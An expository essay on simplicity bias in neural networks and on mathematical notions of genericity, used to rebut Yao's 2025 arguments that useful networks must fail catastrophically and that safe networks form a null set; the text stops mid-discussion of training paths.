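# Simplicity bias in trained networks and genericity arguments for unavoidable failure

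## What a network can represent and what training makes it learn

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to compute simple functions far more often than they would if all possible functions were equally likely. Researchers have studied it mainly as a possible explanation for why very large networks make good predictions on data they have never seen. It also bears on a family of arguments that a capable network must sometimes fail because almost all of the functions a large network could represent are badly behaved. Judging those arguments requires distinguishing what a network could compute from what it does compute after training.

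### Weights and functions

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". It computes these outputs using layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The word "weights" usually includes the added constants too.

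Training starts from random weights. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so most papers call the method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

Gradient descent moves a point through weight space, which has one dimension for every weight. Users care about the network's behaviour, which is described in function space. This is the set of all input-output rules under discussion, whatever weights might produce them. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes training as a path through both spaces at once. The parameter–function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes, and it is the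 main subject of *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). Many settings can lead to the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. So one function may take up far more of weight space than another.

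### Universal approximation

Neural networks can, in principle, approximate any continuous function. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently proved versions of this result, known as the universal approximation theorem. In its usual modern form, the theorem is that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network with a single layer of units between input and output whose value differs from f(x) by less than ε at every x in the region. Almost any nonlinear unit will work, as long as the function it applies is not a polynomial.

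The course notes *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) give a short proof of a simple case, in which f takes one input between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than M times the change in the input. The proof cuts the interval into about M/ε pieces, each ε/M wide. Each piece gets one unit, which switches on at the piece's left edge and adds whatever jump brings the total to f's value there. The resulting staircase is never off by more than ε, because f cannot change by more than ε within a piece. With M = 10 and ε = 0.01, this takes 1,000 units.

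With more inputs, the pieces become boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially. Dividing each input's range into ten pieces gives ten million boxes for 7 inputs, and 10^784 for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Sutherland points out that approximating arbitrary continuous functions requires this exponential growth, so a different proof would not avoid it.

Halverson finds two "blind spots" in the theorem. The first is size, and Cybenko had already suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The second is how to find the weights. The theorem shows that good weights exist, but not that gradient descent from a random start will find them. Sutherland notes that finding the best weights is computationally intractable (NP-hard) in the worst case, even for a single ReLU unit. Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that any lack of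 success in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. This is correct, but "inadequate learning" includes most of what we want to understand.

Universal approximation is not special to neural networks. Polynomials have this property, as Weierstrass proved in 1885, and so do lookup tables. The forum essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* uses this point to argue that universal approximation explains little about why networks work. The transformers used in today's language models have an analogous property for sequences. These results concern which functions a model can approximate, so concluding that networks must succeed, or must fail, requires a further premise about which of those functions training selects.

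### Functions of seven bits

A yes/no function of seven bits assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, from 0000000 to 1111111. Each function corresponds to a different string of 128 bits, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

A network doesn't need to be large to represent these functions. A theorem of Hornik and colleagues implies that 128 hidden units, one for each possible input, are enough to represent any of them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that 2n + d weights are enough for n points with d coordinates each, which is 263 weights here. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, roughly 2,000 weights, and checked that it could express almost all of the 2^128 functions.

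Suppose we know the correct answers for 64 of the inputs. Those labels fix 64 bits of the string and leave the other 64 free, so 2^64 functions, about 1.8 × 10^19, still fit the data perfectly. At any unlabeled input, exactly half of these functions output 1 and half output 0, whatever the labels were, so picking a function uniformly at random amounts to tossing a coin for each remaining input. On average, the chosen function gets 32 of the 64 right. The chance that it gets 58 or more right, about 90 percent, is roughly 1 in 220 billion. More data would not improve accuracy on the unlabeled inputs, since even with 127 labels two functions remain, and they differ on the last input.

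*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) compared such a uniform learner with ordinary networks trained on the same kind of problem. The uniform learner did no better than chance, while the networks did far better whenever the target function was simple.

There are three ways to pick a function at random. The first is to draw uniformly from function space, which gives each of the 2^128 functions the same probability. The second is to draw the network's weights at random, for instance from a bell curve, and see which function the network computes. The probability of getting a function f this way is the prior P(f). It equals the share of weight space that maps to f, measured under the bell curve, and is much larger for simple functions than for complex ones. The third is to train the network from random weights by gradient descent until it gets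 all 64 labelled inputs right, then record the resulting 128-bit string. Mingard and colleagues did this from 1,000 random starts for each of several target functions. Different starts ended at different functions, so training also defines a probability distribution over function space.

These definitions allow the distributions to differ. A claim about "almost all functions" typically concerns something like the uniform draw, but nobody deploys a network chosen by drawing functions uniformly.

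### Networks that fit noise

For networks of practical size nobody can list the functions, but an experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes a similar point. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several standard networks on it, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again, without changing the settings of the training procedure. These are their results without any of the usual devices for discouraging overfitting:

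| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10 percent accuracy. The networks had memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They could also fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on more than a million random labels.

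The result is ten years old, and it was hard to reconcile with the learning theory of the time. Classical theory explains good predictions by limits on what a learner can represent. If a class of functions is too small to fit noise, then fitting real data is evidence that the learner has found a real pattern. The networks in the experiment had no such limit, and gradient descent found functions that predict badly whenever fitting the labels required it. Yet with true labels the small Inception network classified most of the unseen photographs correctly, although 10^10,000 ways of labelling the test set were compatible with a perfect training score. Adding the usual methods for preventing overfitting raised its test accuracy only to about 89 percent, so they cannot be the main reason it predicted well.

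Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, treat this "generalization puzzle" as still open. The random-label experiment rules out the idea that networks predict well because they cannot represent bad functions. The explanation therefore has to lie in which of the functions that fit the training data training arrives at, and in how well that choice suits the data. The experiment does not itself establish a preference for simple functions.

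### Measuring simplicity and failure

The usual measure of a function's simplicity is description length. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Among the seven-bit functions, "always answer 0" and "copy the first bit" both have very short programs. A function whose 128 outputs are set by coin tosses generally has no description much shorter than the full table of outputs. There are fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^128 functions can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the table. A uniform draw therefore almost always yields a complex function.

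No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, so experimenters use substitutes. Mingard and colleagues use a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the idea behind common file-compression programs, which gives a low value to strings with many repeated patterns. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction, although people often infer one from the other. If simple functions predict well, it is because the targets people care about tend to be simple too, which is an assumption about the world.

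The failure set of a network is the set of inputs on which its output counts as unacceptable. In the seven-bit example, it could be the set of inputs where the network and the target disagree. Both its size and its location matter. Cybenko proved that a network can classify inputs with an arbitrarily small failure set, but noted that the result does not guarantee where the misclassified inputs lie.

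Whether a network has adversarial examples depends on where its failure set lies. An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make the network's answer wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda photograph that a network labels correctly, although it mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a human. In the formal definition in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the network classifies x correctly but gives x + η a different label, for some change η of length at most ε. The correctly classified input x therefore lies within ε of the failure set.

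Even when a network fails on a fairly small set of inputs, every other input can be close to one of those failures. Hamming's error-correcting code, for example, consists of 16 seven-bit strings chosen so that every other seven-bit string is one flipped bit away from one of them. A network that was wrong on only those 16 inputs would be right on 112 of 128, or 87.5 percent, but flipping a single bit could turn any of its correct answers into an error.

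The Lipschitz constant limits how close such errors can be. It is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input, or the largest value of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of inputs. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever its score is above zero, and its Lipschitz constant is 10. An input with a score of 0.5 then has to move by at least 0.05 before the answer can change. A low constant guarantees that nearby inputs get similar scores, but a high one proves little, because the output may change fastest far from any input that matters. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so *CLIP* (2021), a method for training networks to have a low constant, estimates it from a finite set of input pairs.

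A function can have a short description and still be highly sensitive to its input. The parity function, for example, outputs 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 otherwise, so flipping any single bit changes the output.

According to some arguments, a trained network must behave badly because almost all the functions it can represent behave badly. The question is whether this follows, given that training is biased toward simple functions, and which failures remain if it doesn't.

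## What it means for a property to be generic

There are 2^128 seven-bit functions, so we can define "almost all" of them by counting. Counting doesn't work for continuous functions, even those of one variable, because there are infinitely many. Mathematicians call a property generic if almost all members of a space have it, but they have several definitions of "almost all", which give different answers even for the numbers between 0 and 1.

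### Null sets and meagre sets

In measure theory, a set of real numbers is null if intervals of total length as small as you like can cover it. The rational numbers are null because, for any ε > 0, we can list them and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on, for a total length of at most ε. A draw from a continuous distribution lands in a null set with probability zero. The same definition works in any finite number of dimensions, with boxes in place of intervals, so it applies to the weights of a network. "Almost all" means all but a null set.

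Topology defines genericity using nearness rather than length or probability. A set is open if every point in it has some room around it that also belongs to the set, and dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every point of the space. If a property holds on an open dense set, a point in that set keeps the property under any small enough change, and a point that lacks the property can gain it by an arbitrarily small change. A set is comeagre, or "residual", if it contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets, and its complement is then called meagre. When topologists call a property generic, they usually mean that it holds on a comeagre set.

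René Baire introduced meagre sets in 1899, under the name "first category". His category theorem implies that a comeagre set in a complete metric space (roughly, one with no missing limit points) is dense, and so not empty. *The Uncountability of the Unit Interval* (2012) uses this to give a short proof that the interval from 0 to 1 is uncountable. Removing one point from the interval leaves an open dense set. If a countable list contained every point, removing them all would leave a comeagre set with nothing in it, which the theorem rules out.

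Both definitions count the rationals as negligible, but they lead to opposite conclusions about some other sets. *Prevalence* (Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, 1992) collects examples, including the set of Liouville numbers, which fractions approximate extraordinarily well. A number x is a Liouville number if for every n there is a fraction p/q, with q at least 2, such that 0 < |x − p/q| < 1/q^n. Liouville's example is 0.110001000…, which has a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. Cutting it off after the sixth place gives a fraction with denominator q = 10^6 and an error of about 10^−24, or 1/q^4. Cutting it off after the 24th place gives an error of about 1/q^5, where q is now 10^24.

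The Liouville numbers are comeagre. For each n, let U_n be the set of numbers that satisfy the inequality for at least one fraction. U_n is open because it is a union of open intervals, and it is dense because every interval contains a fraction. The Liouville numbers are the numbers that belong to every U_n.

The Liouville numbers also have measure zero. Between 0 and 1, the fractions with denominator q contribute intervals of total length at most 2/q^(n−1). Summed over all q ≥ 2, this bound is about 0.004 for n = 10 and less than 0.000004 for n = 20. For every n, these intervals cover the Liouville numbers between 0 and 1, and their total length shrinks toward zero as n grows. A random draw therefore produces a Liouville number with probability zero, even though almost every number is one in the topological sense.

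Topological and measure-theoretic genericity also differ in problems that nobody designed as counterexamples. One example is the sequence produced by starting with a complex number z and repeatedly applying the map z → e^z. Hunt and colleagues cite a proof that for a comeagre set of starting points, the sequence comes arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. But for all but a null set of starting points, it accumulates only at 0, 1, e, e^e and so on, so a starting point picked at random will almost surely not show the topologically generic behaviour.

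### Why function space needs a third definition

Function space has no counterpart of ordinary volume, so we can't simply carry over the measure definition of genericity, which we might prefer because it is the one connected to probability. Take the continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1, with the distance between two functions defined as the largest gap between their values. Suppose we had a volume that didn't change when we added a fixed function to every member of a set. A ball of radius 1 around the zero function contains infinitely many non-overlapping balls of radius 1/4, for instance those centered on functions with a single narrow bump of height 0.7, each in a different place. These small balls all have the same volume, so if the big ball's volume is finite, each small ball must have volume zero. Countably many balls of radius 1/4 cover the whole space, so its volume would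 be zero too. The only alternative is that every ball, however small, has infinite volume.

There are many probability distributions over functions, such as the one given by Brownian motion and the prior P(f) given by a network with random weights. But each favours some functions over others, and adding a fixed function to every member of a null set can produce a set that isn't null. A claim about "almost every function" under such a distribution therefore depends on how the functions are drawn.

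Hunt and colleagues proposed prevalence as a substitute. They call a set S of functions shy if some probability distribution, confined to a compact set, gives probability zero to S and to every shifted copy of S. (A compact set is closed and can be covered, at any scale, by finitely many balls of that size.) A property is prevalent if the functions that lack it form a shy set. The usual way to prove this is to find a "probe", a finite-dimensional family of functions such that, for every function f, adding almost any member of the family to f gives a function with the property.

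For example, having a nonzero integral is a prevalent property, with the constant functions as a probe. For any integrable function f on the unit interval, the integral of f + c is the integral of f plus c, which is zero for exactly one value of c.

In finite dimensions the shy sets are exactly the null sets, so prevalence extends the ordinary notion of "almost every". Jens Christensen introduced the same idea in 1972, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledged his work in an addendum. A prevalent property can still have probability zero under a particular distribution, such as one that always picks the same function lacking the property, because prevalence does not specify how functions are drawn at random.

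Prevalence and category can give opposite answers about functions as well as numbers. *On the Hausdorff dimension of graphs of prevalent continuous functions*, by Bayart and Heurteaux, compares results on how rough the graph of a continuous function is, measured by Hausdorff dimension, which is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled region. The graph has dimension 1, the lowest possible value, for a comeagre set of continuous functions on an interval, but dimension 2, the highest, for a prevalent set. The paper suggests that category is not "the good notion of genericity" for this question, because it makes a generic function look quite regular.

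### What generic smooth functions look like

The two definitions agree on several standard theorems about smooth functions, which are functions that can be differentiated any number of times. The main tool is René Thom's transversality theorem, which makes precise the habit of counting equations and unknowns. When two curves in a plane meet, they typically cross at an angle, and a small nudge doesn't remove the crossing. In three-dimensional space, two curves typically miss each other, and a small nudge separates any that touch. Two objects are transverse if their directions together span the whole space wherever they meet, so curves that never meet are also transverse.

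Thom applied this to conditions on a function's value and derivatives at a point. For a generic smooth function of n variables, a condition of r independent equations holds on a set of dimension n − r, or nowhere if r > n. *The Local Structure of Smooth Maps of Manifolds* (Bloom, 2004) proves the theorem with "generic" meaning comeagre, and Hunt and colleagues prove a version for prevalence.

A critical point of a smooth function with n variables and one output is a point where all n first derivatives are zero. If the function gives the height of a landscape, its critical points include peaks, valley bottoms and mountain passes. Setting the derivatives to zero gives n equations in n unknowns, so the critical points of a generic function are isolated. A critical point is degenerate if the matrix of second derivatives also has determinant zero. This makes n + 1 equations in n unknowns, so a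 generic function has no degenerate critical points. Functions without degenerate critical points are called Morse functions, and Bloom shows that they form an open dense set.

The function x³ isn't Morse, because its first and second derivatives are both zero at x = 0. Subtracting 0.03x makes it Morse, because the new function has critical points at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1, and its second derivative is nonzero at both. Adding 0.03x also works, because the resulting function has no critical points.

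Whitney (1955), in *On singularities of mappings of Euclidean spaces*, worked out the case of smooth maps from the plane to the plane. A point is singular if the 2 × 2 matrix of first derivatives has determinant zero, which means the map squashes some direction. This is one equation in two unknowns, so the singular points of a generic map form curves. At most points of such a curve, the map folds the plane like a sheet of paper. At isolated points, the squashed direction runs along the curve, and the map has a cusp. Having all four first derivatives vanish at once would require satisfying four equations in two unknowns, which doesn't happen generically.

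*Whitney's Classification of C∞(R2,R2)* (Li, 2010) states that, in suitable coordinates, every fold looks like (x, z) ↦ (x, z²) and every cusp looks like (x, z) ↦ (x, z³ − xz). The fold map sends (x, z) and (x, −z) to the same point and is singular along the line z = 0. The cusp map is singular along the parabola x = 3z², which it maps to a curve with a sharp point. Outputs inside this curve come from three inputs, and outputs outside it come from one.

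Folds and cusps are also the simplest of Thom's seven "elementary catastrophes". In this term, "catastrophe" names a geometric shape and doesn't imply harm. Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, uses Whitney's theorem to argue that useful AI systems must fail catastrophically. The theorem describes which singularities a generic map has. These singularities lie on curves and at isolated points, which together have measure zero in the plane.

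### Generic continuous functions are much rougher

Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz both proved in 1931 that a generic continuous function on an interval has no derivative at any point. Karl Weierstrass had found one such function in the nineteenth century, and many people considered it an oddity.

The proof uses Baire's theorem. For each whole number n, let E_n be the set of functions f that have at least one point x with |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ n|y − x| for every y in the interval. A function with a derivative at even one point belongs to some E_n. Each E_n is closed, so it remains to show that it contains no ball. Given any f, pick a polynomial close to it, and let M be a bound on the size of the polynomial's slope. Add a sawtooth of tiny height whose teeth are steeper than M + n. The result is still close to f, but it is too steep everywhere to belong to E_n. So the complement of each E_n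 is open and dense, and the functions that belong to no E_n form a comeagre set.

Nowhere-differentiable functions are also prevalent, but Hunt and colleagues show that a one-dimensional probe can't prove this. If the probe consists of the multiples of a continuous function g, then adding λg to f(x) = −xg(x) gives (λ − x)g(x), which is differentiable at x = λ even if g is not. The proof therefore uses a two-dimensional probe.

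A small change in the definition can reverse the result. According to an addendum to *Some peculiarities of order 2 bases of N and the Erdos-Turan conjecture* (2015), Stanisław Saks proved that the functions with no one-sided derivative anywhere, not even an infinite one, form a meagre set. This helps explain why it took so long for anyone to find one.

A generic continuous function is not differentiable at any point, while a generic smooth function has derivatives of every order and only isolated critical points. These facts are consistent because the smooth functions are a meagre subset of the continuous ones. When we call a function generic, we therefore need to specify both the space of functions and the sense of "almost all".

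### Density does not pass a generic property down

The universal approximation theorem shows that the functions networks can compute are dense among the continuous functions. This does not imply that a large network must share the properties of a generic continuous function. Polynomials are also dense among the continuous functions on an interval, and every polynomial is smooth, but the generic continuous function is nowhere differentiable. The density of polynomials even helps to prove that most continuous functions are nowhere differentiable. The proof above uses it to obtain a polynomial, and Vesneske's *Continuous, Nowhere Differentiable Functions* uses it for the same result.

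Closeness in value does not constrain slope. For example, the infinite sum of the terms 2^(−k/2) cos(2^k x) for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on is a Weierstrass-type function that is nowhere differentiable. Its first 21 terms add up to a smooth function that stays within 0.0024 of it everywhere. Adding more terms brings the sum closer, and any finite number of terms gives a smooth function.

A ReLU network with one input computes a function whose graph is made of straight segments with finitely many corners, so the function has a derivative everywhere except at those corners. No ReLU network of any size has the generic property of being nowhere differentiable.

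Hunt and colleagues showed that every compact set in an infinite-dimensional space is shy. If we limit a network's weights to a closed, bounded range, the functions it can compute on a closed, bounded region of inputs form a compact set, because they vary continuously with the weights. Countably many such sets cover all weights and network sizes for a given type of unit, and a countable union of shy sets is shy. Compact sets in these spaces also contain no balls, so the union is meagre too. By either definition, networks can compute almost no continuous functions exactly, so a property can hold for almost all continuous functions and for no network.

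If a property holds on a nonempty open set, every dense family contains some members that have it, but density doesn't tell us how many. The set must be open and the family dense under the same notion of closeness. If closeness refers only to functions' values, a property that depends on their slopes may not hold on any nonempty open set.

### Four strengths of claim

Arguments that networks must fail differ in how many functions they cover. In the table, "fails" means whatever the example specifies.

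| Claim | Small example | Could a different way of drawing functions matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Some function fails | One of the 2^128 seven-bit functions is wrong on every input | Yes, the draw may almost never produce that function |
| Most functions fail | Of the seven-bit functions that fit 64 correct labels, nearly all get fewer than 58 of the other 64 right | Yes, a different draw may favour the exceptions |
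| Almost every weight setting fails | A unit that computes wx + b for any real x exceeds 100 somewhere whenever w is not zero | Only if the new draw can land on a null set of weights |
| Every function fails | Every function from seven bits to six bits gives two different inputs the same output | No |

The claim that most functions fail is the most sensitive to how the functions are drawn. If "most" means a majority under a uniform draw, the claim may not hold for functions produced by random weights or by training. "Most" can also mean comeagre, which doesn't involve probability. A comeagre set can have measure zero, as the set of Liouville numbers does, so the claim may then be true of almost no function we would ever draw.

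The claim about almost every weight setting depends much less on the choice of distribution. If the exceptions form a null set in weight space, they have probability zero under a bell curve, a uniform distribution over a box, or any other continuous distribution. A bias toward simple functions at random weights, however strong, can't change this, because the exceptions have no volume. Training could in principle still reach them. A finite number of gradient steps from a continuous starting distribution will avoid any given null set with probability one, provided that no step maps a region of positive volume into a null set, and this condition has to be proved for the network in question. Pruning deliberately moves a network onto a null set by setting some weights to exactly zero. The rounded weights that a computer can store also form a null set, so a theorem about real-valued weights needs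 a further argument before it covers them.

Even then, the failure may occur only at very large inputs. With w = 10^−9 and b = 0, for example, the unit in the table exceeds 100 only when x is greater than 10^11.

When every function in a set fails, we can avoid failure only by changing the set, rejecting one of the theorem's assumptions or defining failure differently. But how we sample functions can still affect how large the failure is and where it occurs. For example, a function from seven bits to six that drops the last bit gives each input the same output as just one other input, while a constant function gives all 128 inputs the same output.

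## The argument that generic functions make failure unavoidable

In two papers from 2025, Yao tries to derive unavoidable failure from facts about generic functions. In *The Alignment Trap*, published in June, Yao argued that safe networks are so rare that training will almost surely miss them. In July, Yao applied Whitney's theorem to AI and concluded that any network capable of useful work must be full of catastrophic failures, comparing this limit to the second law of thermodynamics.

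### The premises

The July argument runs as follows:

1. Almost every smooth function is dense with singularities. Yao takes this from Whitney's theorem.
2. Large enough networks can come as close as we like to any smooth function.
3. A randomly chosen large network therefore almost certainly has singularities nearly everywhere. For any ε > 0, there is a size beyond which the chance of a "catastrophe density" below 1 − ε is less than ε.
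4. Near a singularity, a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output.
5. Real tasks are unstable in the same way, as the existence of adversarial examples shows, so a network can't be useful without learning the instability.
6. Every useful network therefore fails close to almost every input.

This argument is appealing because it assumes nothing about the architecture, the data or the training method. If it worked, no improvement in any of them would help. Yao infers that interpretability research, automated safety checks and AI-assisted alignment work are all self-defeating, because each would rely on another universal approximator with the same defect.

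The June paper adds three claims about rarity: the weights of robustly safe ReLU networks form a null set, a generic training path never meets the set of perfectly safe networks, and if exactly one yes/no function of m bits is safe, it is one of 2^(2^m) such functions.

Most of these steps fail whether or not networks prefer simple functions.

### Singularities are sparse, and nothing jumps at them

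Whitney's theorem implies nearly the opposite of the first premise, since the singular points of a generic map from the plane to the plane have no area.

Singular points can't be dense in the usual sense of coming arbitrarily close to every point. They are the points where certain combinations of derivatives equal zero, so they form a closed set, and a closed set that is dense contains every point. If they were dense, a smooth function with one output would have zero slope everywhere and so be constant.

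Outputs also do not jump at a singularity. The matrix of derivatives loses rank there, so the function responds less than usual to movement in some direction. For example, x² has a critical point at 0. Moving the input from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 0.0001, while moving it from 1 to 1.01 changes the output by about 0.02.

The word "catastrophe" comes from a different situation, in which a system settles into an equilibrium that then disappears. Suppose a system's state z settles at a stable solution of z³ − 3z = y. As y increases slowly from −2 to 2, a state that starts at z = −2 rises gradually to −1. Beyond that point the lower solution no longer exists, and z jumps to about 2. The fold causes this jump because z has to satisfy the equation. An ordinary feedforward network computes its output directly from its input, so its scores vary continuously.

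A network's label can still change abruptly at the decision boundary, where one score overtakes another. But at a typical point on that boundary, the difference between the scores has a nonzero slope, so the point isn't a singularity. Whitney's theorem doesn't address how close inputs lie to the boundary.

To get from smooth functions to random networks, Yao sketches a proof that puts a probability distribution on the weights, which gives a distribution over functions. Yao assumes that this converges to a distribution over all smooth functions as networks grow. Even if it did, a property with probability one in the limit could have probability zero at every finite size. For example, a decimal point followed by n random digits is always a rational number, but as n grows, its distribution converges to the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, under which a number is irrational with probability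 one.

### Adversarial examples do not show that tasks are unstable

When someone alters a photograph of a panda imperceptibly and a network's answer changes, the correct answer is still "panda". If the correct answer had changed too, changing the output would not have been a mistake, and nobody would call the image an adversarial example. Adversarial examples therefore show that networks differ from the tasks we set them, but they are poor evidence that the tasks themselves are unstable.

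Some useful tasks involve abrupt changes. Adding "not" to a contract can reverse its meaning, and moving one pawn can turn a won chess position into a lost one. A network can give correct outputs across these changes, so needing to learn them doesn't imply that it has to fail.

Yao also appeals to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to changes in its weights. In trained networks, the ratio between the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues is typically 10^6 to 10^8, and Yao infers that small changes to inputs must have explosive effects. But the matrix describes the effects of changing the weights, and an adversarial example changes only the input. For example, a network that computes (w₁ + w₂)x has a matrix proportional to one with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), whose eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The ratio is infinite, yet when both weights are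 0.5 the network computes x, so its output changes by the same amount as its input.

### Counting the corners of a ReLU network

For ReLU networks, Yao replaces singularities with corners, the places where a unit switches on or off. The main numerical example uses a network with 100 units, two-dimensional inputs from a disc of radius 1, and δ = 0.01. Yao calculates a density of 0.43 and concludes that "over 40% of the input space is catastrophically unstable".

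Yao doesn't give the constants behind this figure, but it is reasonable for what it counts. Suppose all 100 units are in one layer. Each unit switches on along a straight line, and the band of points within 0.01 of a random line through the disc covers about 1 percent of the disc's area. If all 100 lines cross the disc, the bands together cover about 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. If only 56 cross it, they cover 43 percent.

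So a large share of the inputs lie near a corner, but the output is continuous there and only its slope changes abruptly. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 10, then moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.1, whether or not a corner is nearby.

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) use the distance to the nearest corner more sensibly, as a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example. Two inputs with no corner between them lie in the same linear piece of the function, so they are unlikely to get different labels. Because the distance is only a lower bound, a nearby corner is little evidence of a nearby adversarial example. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits and found that the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units. The inputs were close to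 corners throughout training, yet the finished networks classified 95 to 98 percent of the test images correctly.

Yao's more general bound relies on the number of linear pieces growing exponentially with the size of the network, which is possible only with special weights. A network of 3n + 4 ReLU units can compute a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, but Hanin and Rolnick showed that adding a little random noise to its weights destroys most of the teeth. They also proved that with random weights, the average number of pieces along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units, and training changed this very little in their experiments.

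For large networks, Yao gives another formula, in which the density is at least 1 − exp(−αC/δ^(d−1)), where C is the size of the network, d is the number of inputs and α is about 0.347 when d = 2. This bound can't be right, because it rises toward 1 as δ shrinks. Any change smaller than δ is also smaller than 2δ, so shrinking δ can only reduce the number of catastrophic inputs, as it does in the formula behind the 100-unit example.

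The mistake matters because Yao uses this formula to calculate the largest safe network. With two inputs, δ = 0.001 and an allowed density of 1 percent, the maximum size is about 2.8 × 10^−5 parameters, so even a single parameter is some 35,000 times too many. Yao observes that GPT-4, taken to have 10^12 parameters, exceeds the limit by a factor of around 10^17, and concludes that the smallest useful network is larger than the largest safe one. But a network with one weight, set to zero, also exceeds the limit, even though it gives the same output for every input. Every possible network exceeds the limit, so we can't use it to learn anything about the useful ones.

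### Robustly safe networks have positive volume

In the June paper, a network is ε-robustly safe if it produces no catastrophic output on any input, or on any perturbation of an input smaller than ε. Yao claims that the weights of such networks form a null set. In the proof, Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights and must be at least ε for a safe network. Yao then argues that a small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε, so there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one, and concludes that the safe set is null.

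Neither step works. If the margin is 2ε, then by continuity it stays above ε for every small enough change. And a set can have points outside it arbitrarily close to each of its members without having measure zero. The irrational numbers are an example, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to each of them.

We can prove the opposite under mild conditions: if a network is safe, it stays safe after any small enough change to its weights. Suppose that the inputs to be checked, including the perturbed ones, form a closed and bounded set K, and that the set D of catastrophic outputs is closed. Start from any weights that are safe on K. The network's outputs on K form a closed and bounded set that doesn't meet D, so the two sets are at least some distance r > 0 apart. Because the output depends continuously on the weights and the input, and K is closed and bounded, a small enough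 change to the weights moves every output on K by less than r. No output on K can then reach D, so the changed network is also safe on K.

So the safe weights form an open set. It isn't empty, because we can set all the weights to zero and choose the final constants to give the same harmless output for every input. A nonempty open set contains a ball, so the safe set has positive volume.

For example, suppose a unit computes wx + b for x between −1 and 1, and any output of 1 or more counts as catastrophic. The unit is safe exactly when |w| + b < 1. If we draw w and b independently from a standard normal distribution, the unit is safe about 58 percent of the time. The limit on x matters because if x could be any real number, only units with w = 0 would be safe, and those do form a null set. Inputs such as pixel values and texts of limited length are bounded, like x in this example.

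The same argument applies to useful networks, not just to useless ones with a constant output. If some network is robustly safe and its loss is below a required level, all the networks in a small ball around it also meet both conditions. There may be no safe and useful network of a given size, but if there is one, such networks have positive volume. This also undermines Yao's theorem that learning from finite data can't bring the expected risk to zero, since it assumes that safe networks have probability zero before learning starts.

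Yao's own experiment also supports this. Yao drew 50,000 random linear policies and measured how often each was hazardous. Without any training, 186 of them (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability of at most 0.01. Yao presents this as support for the measure-zero results, but a random draw has zero probability of landing in a set of measure zero.

An appendix extends the null-set claim to every positive tolerance. The proof assumes that, for some δ smaller than ε, every network with hazard at most ε also has hazard at most δ. This is backwards, since a looser tolerance admits more networks. If the result were true, the set of all networks would be null, because every network meets a tolerance of 1. Yao wrote that a formal verification in the proof checker Lean was in progress, but Lean would reject this step.

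### Training can approach a null set from every starting point

The June paper's argument about training rests on three assumptions. The first is that the perfectly safe weights form a set of dimension less than n − 1, where n is the number of weights. The second is that the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. The third is that a generic training path that starts outside such a set never enters it. Together they imply that training reaches the safe set with probability zero, but the third assumption already contains almost all of this conclusion.

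Yao defends the assumption by appealing to transversality. In three dimensions, for example, a training path should typically miss a safe set that is also a curve. This is reasonable if the path is independent of the set. But gradient descent moves toward low loss, so its path may not be independent of the set.

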